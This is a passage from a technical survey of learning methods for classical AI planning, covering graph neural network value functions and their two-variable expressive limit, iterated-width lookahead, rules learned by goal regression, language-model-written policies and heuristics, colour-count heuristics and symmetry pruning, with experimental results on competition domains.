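A person wrote the table above. To learn such a function, a program needs a network that accepts any number of objects, but an ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs. The relational graph neural network solves this by using one small network for each predicate and reusing it for every fact with that predicate. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, adapted the design from earlier work on constraint problems.

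For the start state of the delivery example, the input consists of the facts rAt(C), at(p, A) and free(), together with the goal, which appears as a fact with a predicate of its own, goal-at(p, B). The objects are p, A, B and C. The computation has five steps:

1. Each object receives an embedding, a list of numbers that will come to describe it (32 numbers in the 2021 version, 64 in the 2022 one). At the start the embeddings carry no information about the objects.
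2. Each fact sends a message to every object in it. The network for at takes the embeddings of p and A and outputs two messages, one for p and one for A. The network for rAt produces a message for C, and the network for goal-at produces messages for p and B. The fact free() has no objects and sends nothing, which does no harm here because a full gripper shows up as a hold fact.
3. Each object merges its messages by taking the largest number in each position. One further network, the same for all objects, combines the result with the old embedding to produce a new one.
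4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, 30 in these experiments.
5. In the readout, a network processes each final embedding, the program adds the results over all objects, and a last network turns the sum into a single number, the value of the state.

Two rounds are enough to bring together what the delivery table needs.

| Object | What its embedding can record after round 1 | After round 2 |
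|---|---|---|
| p | It lies somewhere and has a destination | The robot is not at the place where it lies |
| A | A package lies here | The package has a destination elsewhere |
| B | A package should come here | That package is lying on the floor |
| C | The robot is here | The robot is here |

The readout can then count the undelivered packages by adding 1 for each, multiply by four and apply the small corrections. Because it sums over all the objects, the same trained weights can be applied to three packages or three hundred. Later versions also mark whether each goal fact is already true, since the network may not be able to compute this for a predicate with two arguments.

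Ståhlberg and his colleagues first trained such networks on exact distances that a planner computed for states of small problems. They chose simplified problems with a single goal fact so that a compact formula for the distance would exist. The resulting policies solved all 306 test problems in eleven domains, and 300 of the plans were as short as possible. In one test, the goal was to put one block on another, and the correct formula used the number of blocks above each of the two. When the researchers looked for these counts inside the trained network, they found that it represented each count poorly but represented their sum well, and the value function needs only the sum.

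Information in these networks moves across one fact per round, so a network with 30 rounds cannot compute the length of a path longer than 30. This limit caused failures in 2022 in a domain where a worker collects spanners along a corridor. Adding facts that state directly which places lie beyond which others fixed this, and a network with two rounds then solved all 36 test problems. But a corridor of 100 places needs about 10,000 of these facts, which makes training much slower.

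### The two-variable limit

The other limit is which states the network can tell apart, however many rounds it has. A message-passing network gives two states the same value if no formula in C2 separates them. C2 is a fragment of logic whose formulas use only two variables and may count ("there are at least three x such that …"). For example, "the robot is where some package lies" is ∃x (rAt(x) ∧ ∃y at(y, x)), with x for the place and y for the package. Formulas can reuse their variables, so C2 can express many properties.

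Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2024), in *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains*, give a simple relation that lies outside C2. A key k opens a lock l if both have the same shape s:

∃s (key(k, s) ∧ lock(l, s)).

The formula needs three variables because it must refer to both k and l while checking s. In the network, the shape merges the messages it receives from the key and the lock. The key's embedding can then record that some lock has the same shape, but not which lock.

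The Logistics domain, where trucks drive within cities and planes fly between them, illustrates this limitation. Two problems start the same way, with two cities that each have an airport and a depot, and one truck, one plane and one package at each airport. In the first problem, each package must go to the depot in its own city, which trucks can do alone. In the second, each package must go to the depot in the other city, which requires a flight. Yet in both problems each package has one present location and one destination, each depot is the destination of one package, and each city has one airport and one depot. If all embeddings start at zero, every message in every round is the same in the two problems, so the network returns the same value for both. Telling them apart requires checking whether a package's present city is also its destination city, which takes a third variable.

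The experiments support the theory. In the 2021 experiments, all six plans that were longer than necessary came from Rovers, a domain where vehicles with different maps collect samples on a planet. To find the cause, Ståhlberg and his colleagues built a simpler domain, Vacuum, in which one of several robots must reach a dirty spot. When all the robots shared one map, the network solved 20 of 20 test problems with shortest plans. When each robot had its own map, it did so on 4 of 20 problems with up to five robots, and on 1 of 20 when the number was not limited. The difficulty therefore came from the separate maps rather than the number of robots. The fact that robot r can go from x to y relates three objects, and the network has to follow chains of such facts for each robot.

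In Logistics, the 2022 policy solved 17 of 28 problems, with plans almost ten times as long as the shortest ones. After the researchers added derived facts, such as which city a package is in, the policy solved all 28, although its plans were still more than five times as long as the shortest ones. This repair requires a person to know which relations are missing.

The 2024 method gives an embedding to each pair of objects rather than to each object, and it adds facts that link the pairs (x, y), (y, z) and (x, z) whenever x and y appear together in some fact and so do y and z. The network can then combine two relations into one. The number of problems solved rose from 10 to 20 out of 20 in Logistics, and from 5 to 20 out of 20 in a grid domain that describes cells by their coordinates. On an ordinary grid, where each cell is an object, two variables are enough, so the need for a third variable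 depends on how the modeller describes the world as well as on the task. Embeddings for all triples of objects would cover every three-variable formula, but 50 objects form 125,000 triples. Extra power can also make training harder. On Gripper, a domain of carrying balls between rooms that needs only two variables, the added facts cut the score from 18 of 18 to 11 of 18. Edge Transformers, which in theory have full three-variable power, solved no Logistics problems.

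### Iterated width

Another response to these limits is to use search for part of the work, provided that the search takes little computation. Iterated width, an algorithm published by Nir Lipovetzky and Hector Geffner in 2012, is a breadth-first search that discards any state that isn't novel enough. A state's novelty is the size of the smallest set of facts that are all true in it and were never all true in any earlier state of the search. The version called IW(1) keeps a state only if it makes at least one fact true for the first time.

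From the start state of the delivery example, IW(1) proceeds as follows.

| Depth | State | Fact not seen before | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | rAt(C), at(p, A), free() | | start |
| 1 | rAt(A), at(p, A), free() | rAt(A) | yes |
| 1 | rAt(B), at(p, A), free() | rAt(B) | yes |
| 2 | rAt(A), hold(p) | hold(p) | yes |
| 3 | rAt(B), hold(p) | none | no |
| 3 | rAt(C), hold(p) | none | no |

The search finds a way to pick up the package but not to deliver it, because it has already seen the robot at B, though without the package. If the robot commits to the state at depth 2 and starts a new search there, the record of seen facts contains only rAt(A) and hold(p). Moving to B now produces a new fact, and at(p, B) is also new one step later. Delivery therefore takes two searches, or "jumps": one to the state where the robot holds the package and one to the state where the package is at B. Delivering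 n packages to B takes 2n jumps.

The number of jumps stays the same however large the map is. On a grid where the robot moves one cell at a time, one jump can cover fifty moves, while a search limited to ten moves cannot reach a package fifty cells away. IW(1) needs little computation because it keeps a state only if some fact is true there for the first time in the search. With ten places and ten packages, it keeps at most 121 of the 200 billion possible states.

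A learned policy can choose among the states that IW(1) reaches instead of choosing single actions. Aichmüller and Geffner proposed this idea in 2025, and *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) removes two obstacles to using it on large problems.

The first obstacle is the number of facts. A Blocksworld problem with 488 blocks, the largest in the 2023 planning competition, has about 238,000 possible facts of the form on(x, y), and IW(1) may keep a state for each one. To reduce this number, Aichmüller and colleagues test novelty on abstracted facts, replacing every argument except one with its type. The fact on(b1, b2) becomes on(b1, block) and on(block, b2), and a state counts as novel if either form is new. With 488 blocks there are only 976 such forms, so the work grows linearly with the number of objects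 instead of quadratically.

The abstraction can make the search discard states it needs. Suppose the robot holds p at A, and another package q is already at B. The search first tries putting p back down at A, which makes at(p, place) true. It then tries putting p down at B, where at(package, B) is already true because of q. Neither abstracted fact is new, so the search would discard the state with p at B, even though that is the state the robot needs. The method therefore leaves any fact that appears in the goal unabstracted. Without that exception, the policy did much worse on the largest problems in most domains. Even with it, abstracted IW(1) loses ordinary IW(1)'s guarantee of solving every problem in which one new fact at a time is enough.

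The other obstacle is evaluating the states in the lookahead. Earlier versions ran the network separately on the complete description of each one, though most differ from the current state in only a few facts. The 2026 method puts the whole lookahead tree into one input. It describes the current state in full and represents each state the search reached as an extra object, linked to the facts it adds and deletes. For the state at depth 2 above, the object s3 comes with added-rAt(s3, A), added-hold(s3, p), deleted-rAt(s3, C) and deleted-at(s3, p, A). Further facts link each state to its parent in the tree and record its depth. Depth matters for the worker collecting spanners, who can walk only forwards, because a jump straight to the farthest spanner puts the others out of reach. One pass through the network scores every jump. Models that had needed more than 24 gigabytes of memory to train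 now need at most four.

Training uses Q-learning with a reward of −1 per jump, so that Q(s, s′) approximates minus the number of jumps to the goal if the robot jumps from s to s′:

Q(s, s′) ≈ −1 + max Q(s′, s″),

where the maximum runs over the next possible jumps s″, and the value is −1 if s′ is already a goal state. In the example, the jump to the state where the robot holds p has the value −2. Jumping only as far as A or B has the value −3, because the robot still needs two more jumps. Since a robot that acts at random rarely reaches the goal, the method also uses hindsight relabelling, which treats something that a failed attempt did achieve as if it had been the goal and learns from that.

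Lookahead reduces the expressive power the network needs in two ways. The values become simpler because the number of jumps to a delivery does not depend on the distance, so the network does not have to compute shortest paths. The search also handles some of the logic. The schema for opening a door can name the key, the lock and their shape in one precondition, and the search checks all three whenever it tries the action. The network only has to rate states with the door open as good.

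Aichmüller and colleagues tested this on three domains known to need more than C2, with 100 problems in each. With the same encoding throughout, policies that chose single actions solved 24 problems in Grid (fetching keys to open doors), 70 in Logistics and 54 in Satellite, while policies that chose jumps solved 100, 97 and 100. Lookahead alone was not enough, since policies that chose jumps solved only 7 of the Logistics problems with the older encoding and ordinary IW(1). On the competition's own problems, the full method solved more than LAMA, a classical planner widely used as a baseline. These policies still search a little at every step, but the amount grows in proportion to the number of objects instead of exponentially.

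### Rules from a single plan

The networks learn from many states. The upper level of BISON, the robot system that Chen and colleagues built on bilevel policies, can learn the delivery strategy from one successful plan, because the schemas already explain why each step was necessary. The technique is goal regression. Given a goal g and an action a that achieves part of it, regression computes what must hold before a so that g holds afterwards:

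regr(g, a) = (g \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a).

The formula removes the facts that the action adds and puts in the facts that the action requires. It applies only if the action deletes nothing in g. Working backwards through the four-step delivery plan gives the following conditions.

| Action, last first | Condition before the action |
|---|---|
| place(p, B) | rAt(B), hold(p) |
| move(A, B) | rAt(A), hold(p) |
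| pick(p, A) | rAt(A), at(p, A), free() |
| move(C, A) | rAt(C), at(p, A), free() |

The method then replaces each object with a variable and attaches the goal fact that the remaining steps achieve. The four lines become four rules, with x for a package and l, l1 and l2 for places:

1. If the robot holds x and is at l, and the goal puts x at l, then place(x, l).
2. If the robot holds x and is at l1, and the goal puts x at l, then move(l1, l).
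3. If x and the robot are at l1, the gripper is empty, and the goal puts x at l, then pick(x, l1).
4. If x is at l1, the robot is at l2, the gripper is empty, and the goal puts x at l, then move(l2, l1).

At each step the program applies the lowest-numbered rule whose conditions hold, considering only goal facts that are not yet true. Rule 1 therefore takes priority over rule 2, so a robot that has arrived puts the package down. Once p is delivered, rule 3 or 4 picks out another package. If the robot drops a package on the way, rule 3 applies and the robot picks it up again without replanning. The rules require facts to be true, never false, so they still work when some packages are out of sight. The two-variable limit does not apply to them either. A plan that opens a door produces a rule with the key, the lock and the shape in one condition, and a database query finds matching objects.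 Finding the rules takes milliseconds, and an engineer can read them.

Chen and colleagues prove that for any domain and any bound C, some finite set of demonstrations leads to rules that solve every problem with "C-bounded goal independence". This property requires that the robot can achieve the parts of the goal independently and in any order, and that a policy of bounded size can achieve each part. The proof works because, however large the problem, its parts fall into finitely many types, and parts of the same type differ only in the names of their objects. One finite policy handles each type, and these policies together form the complete policy. Problems in the delivery domain have this property because no delivery undoes another and each takes at most four steps.

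Building a tower of blocks fails the first condition. If the goal is a on b and b on c, a robot that puts a on b first has to take a off again before it can lift b. A road map fails the second condition if the robot moves one junction at a time. Regression then produces a separate rule for packages at each distance, so a policy learned from demonstrations of up to five junctions has no rule for six. The theorem also guarantees only that a sufficient set of demonstrations exists, without identifying one. It does not cover whether the lower-level controller, a neural network, can carry out the actions that the rules choose, which Chen and colleagues tested on simulated robot arms.

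### Policies as programs

A language model can write a general policy directly as code. In LMPlan, a 2025 planner, Chen and colleagues give the model the domain in PDDL, two example problems and a sample program for a different domain. The model returns a Python program that takes a state and a list of applicable actions and chooses one of the actions. The researchers call the model once per domain, and the program then runs on every problem without it.

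A simple wrapper guards against faulty code by picking a random applicable action whenever the program returns one that is not applicable. Every step is therefore legal, and the run succeeds only when the goal holds, so any plan it produces is valid with respect to the domain model. A bad program can still wander forever without producing a plan. Chen and colleagues found that such policies were faster than search on simpler problems, while search with value functions written by a language model solved more of the complex ones.

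LMPlan accepts the first program that the model writes, whereas *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) improves its programs by evolution. It keeps a population of ten Python planners and scores each by the average length of its plans on five to ten training problems. An independent validator checks every plan, and each failure adds a large penalty to the score. The system repeatedly picks a few planners, favouring those with good scores, and shows them to the language model with their scores and error messages. It asks the model to combine their best parts and introduce changes. Once the model has written ten new planners, the system keeps the best ten of the twenty. After ten such generations, it returns the best planner.

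Murray and colleagues tested GenePlan's evolved planners on eight domains with 30 problems each. A planner's score on a problem is the length of the best plan found by any method divided by the length of its own plan, or 0 if it found none. GenePlan averaged 0.91. Fast Downward, a leading classical planner, averaged 0.93 using its LAMA setting and a limit of 30 minutes per problem. A language model that reasoned step by step and wrote one program without evolution averaged 0.64. When the researchers gave all planners the same score during evolution, so that good ones had no advantage, GenePlan's average fell to about 0.56. The gains therefore come from the feedback, not from asking the model many times.

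Evolving a planner with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, cost $1.82 per domain on average and took about eleven minutes. The finished program needed about half a second per problem. The researchers calculated that GenePlan saves time from the second problem in a domain about trading resources, but only after about 355 problems in a hiking domain that Fast Downward solves in under three seconds. Although the average scores are close, the results vary by domain. GenePlan scored 0.94 against 0.70 on newspaper delivery and 0.71 against 1.00 on a domain about running research projects.

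The studies disagree about how language models arrive at these programs. When Murray and colleagues replaced the names of predicates, actions and objects with generic ones such as "predicate1", GenePlan solved nothing in any domain. This suggests that the model relies on what words like "ferry" and "deliver" mean. Chen and colleagues made a similar change, turning (at dog kitchen) into (p2 o1 o3), and LMPlan sometimes did as well as before or better. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different domains, and Chen and colleagues call for more experiments before drawing a conclusion.

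### Problems without a simple strategy

All of these methods depend on a strategy that is much simpler than the problems it solves, and some domains may not have one. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a worker pushes boxes through a warehouse, and a box pushed into a corner can never come out. The game is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Aichmüller and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to learn a value function good enough to replace search there. Their policy solved only some of the easy Sokoban problems and none in Floortile, where robots paint floor tiles and can easily trap themselves. For Sokoban, GenePlan's language model tried to write its own search algorithm. The resulting program solved no problems, while Fast Downward solved most of them.

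A policy that chooses from a list of possible actions also takes longer as the list grows. In the largest problems of Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches, the first state allows tens of millions of actions, and listing them can take ten minutes. Aichmüller and colleagues suggest that future policies should build an action piece by piece, for instance by choosing the child and then the sandwich.

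A failed policy is also less informative than a failed search. A complete search that examines every reachable state without finding the goal proves that no plan exists. The experiments with learned policies typically stop a run after a thousand steps, when the goal may be one step away or impossible to reach.

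## The case for search guided by learned estimates

Sokoban and similar puzzles have no known simple strategy, so a planner has to try alternatives and back out of dead ends. Many planning researchers therefore keep the search and learn only the heuristic, which determines which states the planner examines first.

The main argument for guiding search with learned estimates is that a wrong estimate can slow the search but cannot produce an invalid plan. The heuristic decides only the order in which the search examines states, while the schemas still govern every step. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, rely on this when they let a language model write the heuristic. In the delivery problem with one package, nine of the twelve states are not goal states, so even with the worst possible heuristic the search finds a plan after at most nine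 expansions.

A slow search can still fail, because the planning competition allows only 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. With ten places and ten packages, at one bit per fact, 8 gigabytes can hold about one in 380 states, so a search with a poor heuristic may run out of memory long before it finds a plan.

One kind of wrong estimate can also prevent the search from finding a plan. A heuristic may return infinity to mark a state as a dead end, and the search then discards that state. If the mark is wrong, the search can lose the only route to the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp therefore ask the language model for a finite value in every solvable state.

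### Counting colours in a graph

Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux (2024), in *Return to Tradition*, introduced WL-GOOSE, which learns a heuristic without a neural network. It adapts a test for telling graphs apart that Weisfeiler and Leman published in 1968. For each state, the program does the following:

1. It draws a graph with a node for every object, every true fact and every goal fact. A line joins each fact to the objects in it, and a label on the line gives the object's position in the fact.
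2. It gives each node a starting colour. All objects share one colour. The colour of a fact depends on its predicate and on whether it is an unmet goal, a goal already met, or a true fact that is not a goal.
3. In each round, it gives every node a new colour, which depends on the node's old colour, its neighbours' old colours and the labels on the lines. Two nodes receive the same new colour only if all of these match.
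4. It counts how often each colour appeared over all the rounds. The list of counts describes the state.

Suppose the robot is at B and holds p, and the goal is at(p, B). The graph has seven nodes. The numbers below are arbitrary names for colours.

| Node | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1: object | 5: object in the gripper with an unmet destination | 11 |
| A and C | 1: object | 6: object that appears in no fact | 12 |
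| B | 1: object | 7: place where the robot is and a package should go | 13 |
| rAt(B) | 2: true rAt fact | 8 | 14 |
| hold(p) | 3: true hold fact | 9 | 15 |
| at(p, B), goal | 4: unmet at goal | 10 | 16: unmet goal whose package is in the gripper and whose place has the robot |

Colour 1 appears four times, colours 6 and 12 twice each, and the other thirteen once. A linear model multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results. For problems with one package, four weights are enough:

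h = 4 × (unmet goals) − 2 × (hold facts) − (colour 16) − (places where the robot stands beside a waiting package).

The last term counts a first-round colour that is absent from this state, so it is 0. The estimate is therefore 4 − 2 − 1 − 0 = 1, which matches the one action that remains. The formula gives the exact distance in all twelve states. The heuristic that ignores deletions gave the same value to first moves to A and B, but the formula gives them 3 and 4, so the search goes straight to the package.

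Colour 16 is available only after the second round. After one round, B has colour 7 whenever the robot is there and a delivery to B is outstanding, even if the package is still at A and the goal is four steps away.

In practice a program finds the weights. Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux ran an optimal planner on small training problems, recorded each state on the resulting plans with its number of remaining steps, and fitted the weights by two standard regression methods. A colour that never came up in training has no weight, so it adds nothing to the estimate. For instance, if two packages are due at B, B has a different colour after round 1, and a model trained on single packages would not apply the correction for colour 16. Its estimate would be one step too high, which would do little harm to a search.

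### Why the simpler method won

Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux tested WL-GOOSE on the ten domains of the 2023 competition's learning track, with 90 test problems each. Its better version solved 502 of the 900 problems. The best graph neural network trained on the same graphs solved about 413, and the network of Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, adapted as a heuristic, solved 365. The FF heuristic, a standard estimate that ignores actions' delete effects, solved 430. LAMA, which combines several heuristics and queues, solved more than WL-GOOSE, with 557.

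The gap between WL-GOOSE and the neural network on the same graphs comes from how many parameters each has to learn, not from a difference in expressive power. Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux prove that the colour counts and such a network can tell apart exactly the same states, so both are subject to the two-variable limit. The network had more than 54,000 parameters, while the linear models had between 108 and about 23,000. With so few small training problems, a large model can easily fit patterns that do not hold in bigger problems. The linear models took at most a few seconds on average to train on an ordinary processor, while the networks needed half a minute or more on a graphics card.

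Two further experiments support the overfitting explanation. Coverage fell from about 491 to 238 when the regression could combine the counts in non-linear ways, and to 328 when the researchers coloured pairs of nodes, which separates more states. Part of the second drop may have occurred because colouring pairs takes much longer. WL-GOOSE also did poorly on problems that involve crossing a map, because a few rounds of recolouring cover only a few steps of road. In Transport, a domain of trucks on a road network, it solved 29 problems, while FF solved 41.

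### Accuracy against speed

A planner's running time is roughly the number of states it rates multiplied by the time each rating takes. Suppose one heuristic takes 10 microseconds per state and a more accurate one takes a millisecond. In 30 minutes a planner can rate 180 million states with the first and 1.8 million with the second. To find a plan in the same time, the planner using the more accurate heuristic has to find it after rating a hundredth as many states.

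Suppose also that each extra package doubles the number of states the search must rate with the fast heuristic but increases it by only 50% with the accurate one. With eight packages, the search is ten times quicker with the fast heuristic. With sixteen, it takes about 0.66 seconds with either. With thirty, it takes three hours with the fast heuristic and three minutes with the accurate one. The accurate heuristic therefore makes the search faster on large problems, provided that it remains accurate on problems much larger than those it learned from.

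In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) ran many standard heuristics on 720 competition problems with the same search algorithm.

| Heuristic | Solved | Ran out of time | Ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind: tells goal states from others, nothing more | 116 | 8 | 550 |
| Goal count: number of unmet goals | 334 | 2 | 336 |
| FF: length of a plan that ignores deletions | 350 | 318 | 3 |
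| LM-cut: a slower estimate, designed for finding shortest plans | 280 | 393 | 0 |

In the remaining cases, the planner ran out of memory before the search began. The fast heuristics fill memory with states, while the slow ones use up the time. Goal count, which involves almost no reasoning, solved nearly as many problems as FF and more than LM-cut.

Chen (2025), in *Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning*, studied this trade-off for colour-count heuristics. He varied six design choices, including the number of rounds, the recolouring method and the regression method. He trained the resulting 1,152 configurations in ten domains and tested them on the 900 competition problems, with one minute for each run. The best configuration used the plain recolouring method and a single round, and solved 447 problems. This configuration also merged duplicate neighbours, so a place with three packages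 looks the same as a place with two. Merging loses information, but it means fewer colours in large problems are new to the model. The best configuration with four rounds solved 410 problems, and the best that coloured pairs of nodes solved 285.

One round is not always enough. In Blocksworld, the best two-round model solved 66 problems, while the best one-round model solved 50. The one-minute limit also favors fast models, so a longer limit might reduce their advantage.

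Chen also compared coverage with how well each model fitted its training data, how long it took to train and how large it was, and found no strong correlation. A heuristic that predicts distances well on small problems may still rank states badly on large ones, or take too long to compute. Anyone choosing between models therefore has to run the planner with each of them. *WLPlan* (Chen, 2024) provides software for such experiments and stores a trained model as a readable text file of colours and weights.

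### Symmetric states

Even with a good heuristic, a search can waste effort on states that differ only in the names of their objects. If ten packages are at A and all must go to B, the robot can deliver them in any order. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of delivered packages, but only the number delivered, from 0 to 10, affects what remains to be done. A heuristic that ignores names gives equivalent states the same value, so it doesn't help the search skip any of them.

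*Learning Efficiency Meets Symmetry Breaking* (Bai, Thiébaux and Trevizan, 2025) introduces Distincter, a planner that removes such duplicates in two ways. Both start from a graph like WL-GOOSE's, with each object's type added.

The first method drops actions. A standard graph program finds the groups of objects that could swap places without changing the graph. If two actions of the same kind use objects from the same groups in the same positions, the planner keeps only one. At the start of the example, it would keep one of the ten pick actions and never generate the other nine states.

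The second method discards some states. Distincter's heuristic is a graph neural network that computes its estimate from a list of numbers called an embedding. Equivalent states have the same embedding. The planner rounds each embedding and stores it in a table, and it discards any new state whose rounded embedding is already there. This adds almost no computation, because the network has to compute the embedding anyway.

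Distincter solved 589 of the 900 competition problems, against 563 for LAMA. Bai and colleagues say it was the first planner with a learned heuristic in recent work to beat LAMA on these problems. Without either kind of pruning, the same planner solved about 530, so it needed to remove duplicates to beat LAMA. Distincter still did poorly in Floortile and Sokoban, which involve finding paths and avoiding dead ends.

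Both methods can discard a state that the planner needs. Suppose there are two keys and two locks, and each key fits one lock. The keys are interchangeable, and so are the locks, but trying key 1 in lock 1 is different from trying it in lock 2. Distincter compares objects one at a time, so it would treat the two actions as the same and might drop the one that works. The network can also give two different states the same embedding, as in the Logistics example of the previous section. Bai and colleagues saw no failures from dropped actions in their experiments and did not add a fallback. Any plan Distincter returns is still valid, but failing to find one no longer proves that none exists.

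### Heuristics written by language models

A heuristic is a short program, so a language model can write one. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested this with a simple procedure. For each domain, they write a prompt containing the PDDL file, the smallest and largest training problems, Python heuristics for two other domains, parts of the planner's code and a checklist of common mistakes. They send the same prompt 25 times to get 25 programs. Then they run the planner with each program on the training problems, with five minutes per problem, and keep the program that solves the most. They break ties with a speed score, which gives 1 point for a problem solved within a second, about 0.6 for one solved in ten seconds and 0 for one that takes the full five minutes. They don't give the results to the language model, and the planner uses the chosen program for every new problem in the domain.

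Most of the improvement came from the first five programs. In two domains where results were still improving, raising the number of programs from 25 to 100 helped little. The experiments cost about seven dollars in total.

Corrêa and colleagues put the programs into Pyperplan, a teaching planner written in Python that supports eight of the ten competition domains. The heuristics written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, solved 373 of 720 test problems. In the same planner, FF solved 243 and search without guidance solved 120. They also compared their planner with Fast Downward, which is written in C++ and runs much faster. The best of six standard heuristics there solved 324, and WL-GOOSE solved 371. The R1 heuristics therefore solved more problems than either, despite running in a slower planner.

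The results varied by domain. In the same planner, DeepSeek R1's heuristics solved 66 Blocksworld problems, compared with 24 for the FF heuristic. They solved 4 in Floortile, where FF solved 10, and 30 in Sokoban, where FF solved 31. The weaker models mostly did worse overall, and a small version of R1 solved only 214 problems in total.

A newer model improves the results without any change to the method. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) repeated the procedure with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It solved 449 problems on the same eight domains, although each run had five minutes instead of thirty.

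Gestrin and Seipp attempted a harder task, finding a heuristic that works in any domain. They used an evolutionary loop like GenePlan's to improve C++ heuristics, scoring them on ten training domains. On eight other domains, the best evolved heuristic solved 368 of 720 problems, and the best of 19 standard heuristics solved 352. That evolved heuristic started as the blind heuristic and became a variant of FF with added penalties, so the models evidently reproduced FF from their training data. The 16-problem lead is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose which evolved heuristics to highlight partly by their test results.

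### Counterexamples and proofs

A language model can learn from a coverage score that its program failed, but not why. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) instead give it a specific failure. They aim for what they call a direct heuristic. A heuristic is direct if every non-goal state that the planner can reach from the initial state, using only actions that lower the heuristic value, has another such action. With a direct heuristic, the planner needs no queue, just as the value-function policies of the previous section need none.

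A program checks this property on the training problems and stops at the first state without an improving action. It sends the language model that state, its value and the values of the states that follow. In one Blocksworld case, block 1 stood on block 2 and block 3 on block 4, and the goal was to swap the two upper blocks. The first heuristic gave this state the value 4, but lifting either block raised it to 5, because the heuristic added a penalty for blocked destinations only when the arm was holding a block. The corrected heuristic detected the mutual blocking before either block was lifted, so the value was 6 at first and fell to 5 after a lift.

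This method needed an average of 3.4 programs per domain instead of 25. Evaluating them took about eleven minutes per domain, compared with 206 processor hours for the 2025 procedure. The resulting heuristics solved 623 of the 900 problems without a queue, while the 25-program method with Gemini 3.1 Pro and greedy best-first search solved 573. The planner got stuck only once in 2,700 test runs. Nearly all other failures hit the time limit, so speed still mattered even with almost perfect guidance. However, the check covers only the training problems, and a planner without a queue cannot recover if it gets stuck.

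A valid plan may also be longer than necessary. A\* returns a shortest plan only if the heuristic never overestimates, and learned heuristics generally do overestimate in some states. The delivery table in the previous section, for example, gives 7 for a state whose shortest plan has six steps. Tests on examples cannot rule out such errors in larger problems, so Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, have a coding agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol write a proof along with the heuristic. A small, trusted program in the Lean proof system then checks it. The proof has to establish two conditions for problems of every size:

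- h(s) = 0 in every goal state.
- h(s) ≤ 1 + h(s′) whenever one action leads from s to s′.

The value can then fall by at most 1 per action and must end at 0, so it is at most n in any state with a plan of n steps. For a domain where a lift carries passengers, the agent counted two actions for each waiting passenger, one for each passenger aboard, and one for each other floor the lift still has to visit. Boarding or leaving lowers this total by one, and a move reaches at most one of the required floors. The same formula gives 5 for the delivery state with the six-step plan.

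With five minutes per problem, LeanPlan solved 281 of the 900 competition problems, and Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, solved 221. Most of the lead comes from Spanner, the domain with the one-way corridor, where LeanPlan's heuristic detects when too few spanners remain within reach. In the other nine domains, LeanPlan solved 209 problems and Scorpion 191. The researchers also created three domains for the test so that the language model could not have seen them in training. On these, LeanPlan solved 67 of 270 problems and Scorpion 51. Writing a heuristic and its proof took 70 minutes and cost about 17 dollars per domain.

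A proof may depend on assumptions that PDDL does not enforce, for example that at most one block stands directly on any other. LeanPlan checks these assumptions on each new problem and does not use the heuristic if one fails, which happened in 3 of 1,170 test problems. The checks also exposed an error in one of the competition's Floortile training problems, where the initial state listed a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it, so a second robot could have driven onto the same tile. Like VAL's checks, the proofs hold only for the PDDL model.

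## The case for learning the logical model from experience

Almost every method so far has started from a domain model that a person wrote, and many robotics researchers think writing these models is the bottleneck. *Learning Symbolic Operators for Task and Motion Planning* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2021) points out that all the popular systems for connecting symbolic plans to robot movements relied on hand-written operators, so each new domain needed an expert. One omission can spoil the plans, as happened with the tool bench in the Minecraft-like world of Illanes and colleagues.

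The alternative is to derive the model from the robot's own records. This saves labour and also fits the model to the skills the robot actually has. If its gripper can't lift wide boxes, the records will contain no successful pick of a wide box, whereas an engineer may not think to mention width.

### Symbols from skills and from pictures

In 2018, George Konidaris, Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez published an influential method for learning symbols from skills the agent already has. It works in the opposite direction from systems such as LEAGUE, which use a schema to determine where a skill may start and where it should stop. The agent learns to recognise the set of states in which each skill can start and the set in which it ends, and these sets become the symbols. They are enough for planning because a planner can decide whether place can follow pick by checking whether all the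 states in which pick ends are states in which place can start. Silver, Chitnis and colleagues note in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2022) that the method relies on an abstract subgoal property, which roughly means that a skill must bring the things it affects to the same result wherever it began and leave everything else unchanged.

LatPlan, which Masataro Asai and Alex Fukunaga presented in the same year, starts from pairs of images taken before and after an action in puzzles such as sliding tiles. A neural network compresses each image into a string of zeros and ones and learns to rebuild the image from it. A planner then searches for a path from the starting image's string to the goal image's string, and the network turns the strings on that path back into images. People don't have to define the predicates, but each bit is a fact without arguments, so what the system learns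 about one tile does not carry over to another tile or to a larger puzzle.

### Operators from before-and-after states

If the predicates and the labelling function already exist, a program can learn the schemas by comparing records. The simplest procedure puts all transitions with the same effects into one group, replaces their objects with variables, and keeps what the whole group has in common. In *SymSkill* (Shao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the formulas are

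add = ⋂ (s′ \ s),  del = ⋂ (s \ s′),  pre = ⋂ s,

where s is the state before the action, s′ is the state after it, and each intersection runs over the transitions in the group.

Suppose the delivery domain also has a predicate, sealed(x), for packages with tape on them, and the robot has recorded three successful picks, each in a problem with one package.

| Record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
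| 1 | rAt(A), at(p, A), sealed(p), free() | rAt(A), sealed(p), hold(p) |
| 2 | rAt(C), at(q, C), sealed(q), free() | rAt(C), sealed(q), hold(q) |
| 3 | rAt(B), at(r, B), free() | rAt(B), hold(r) |

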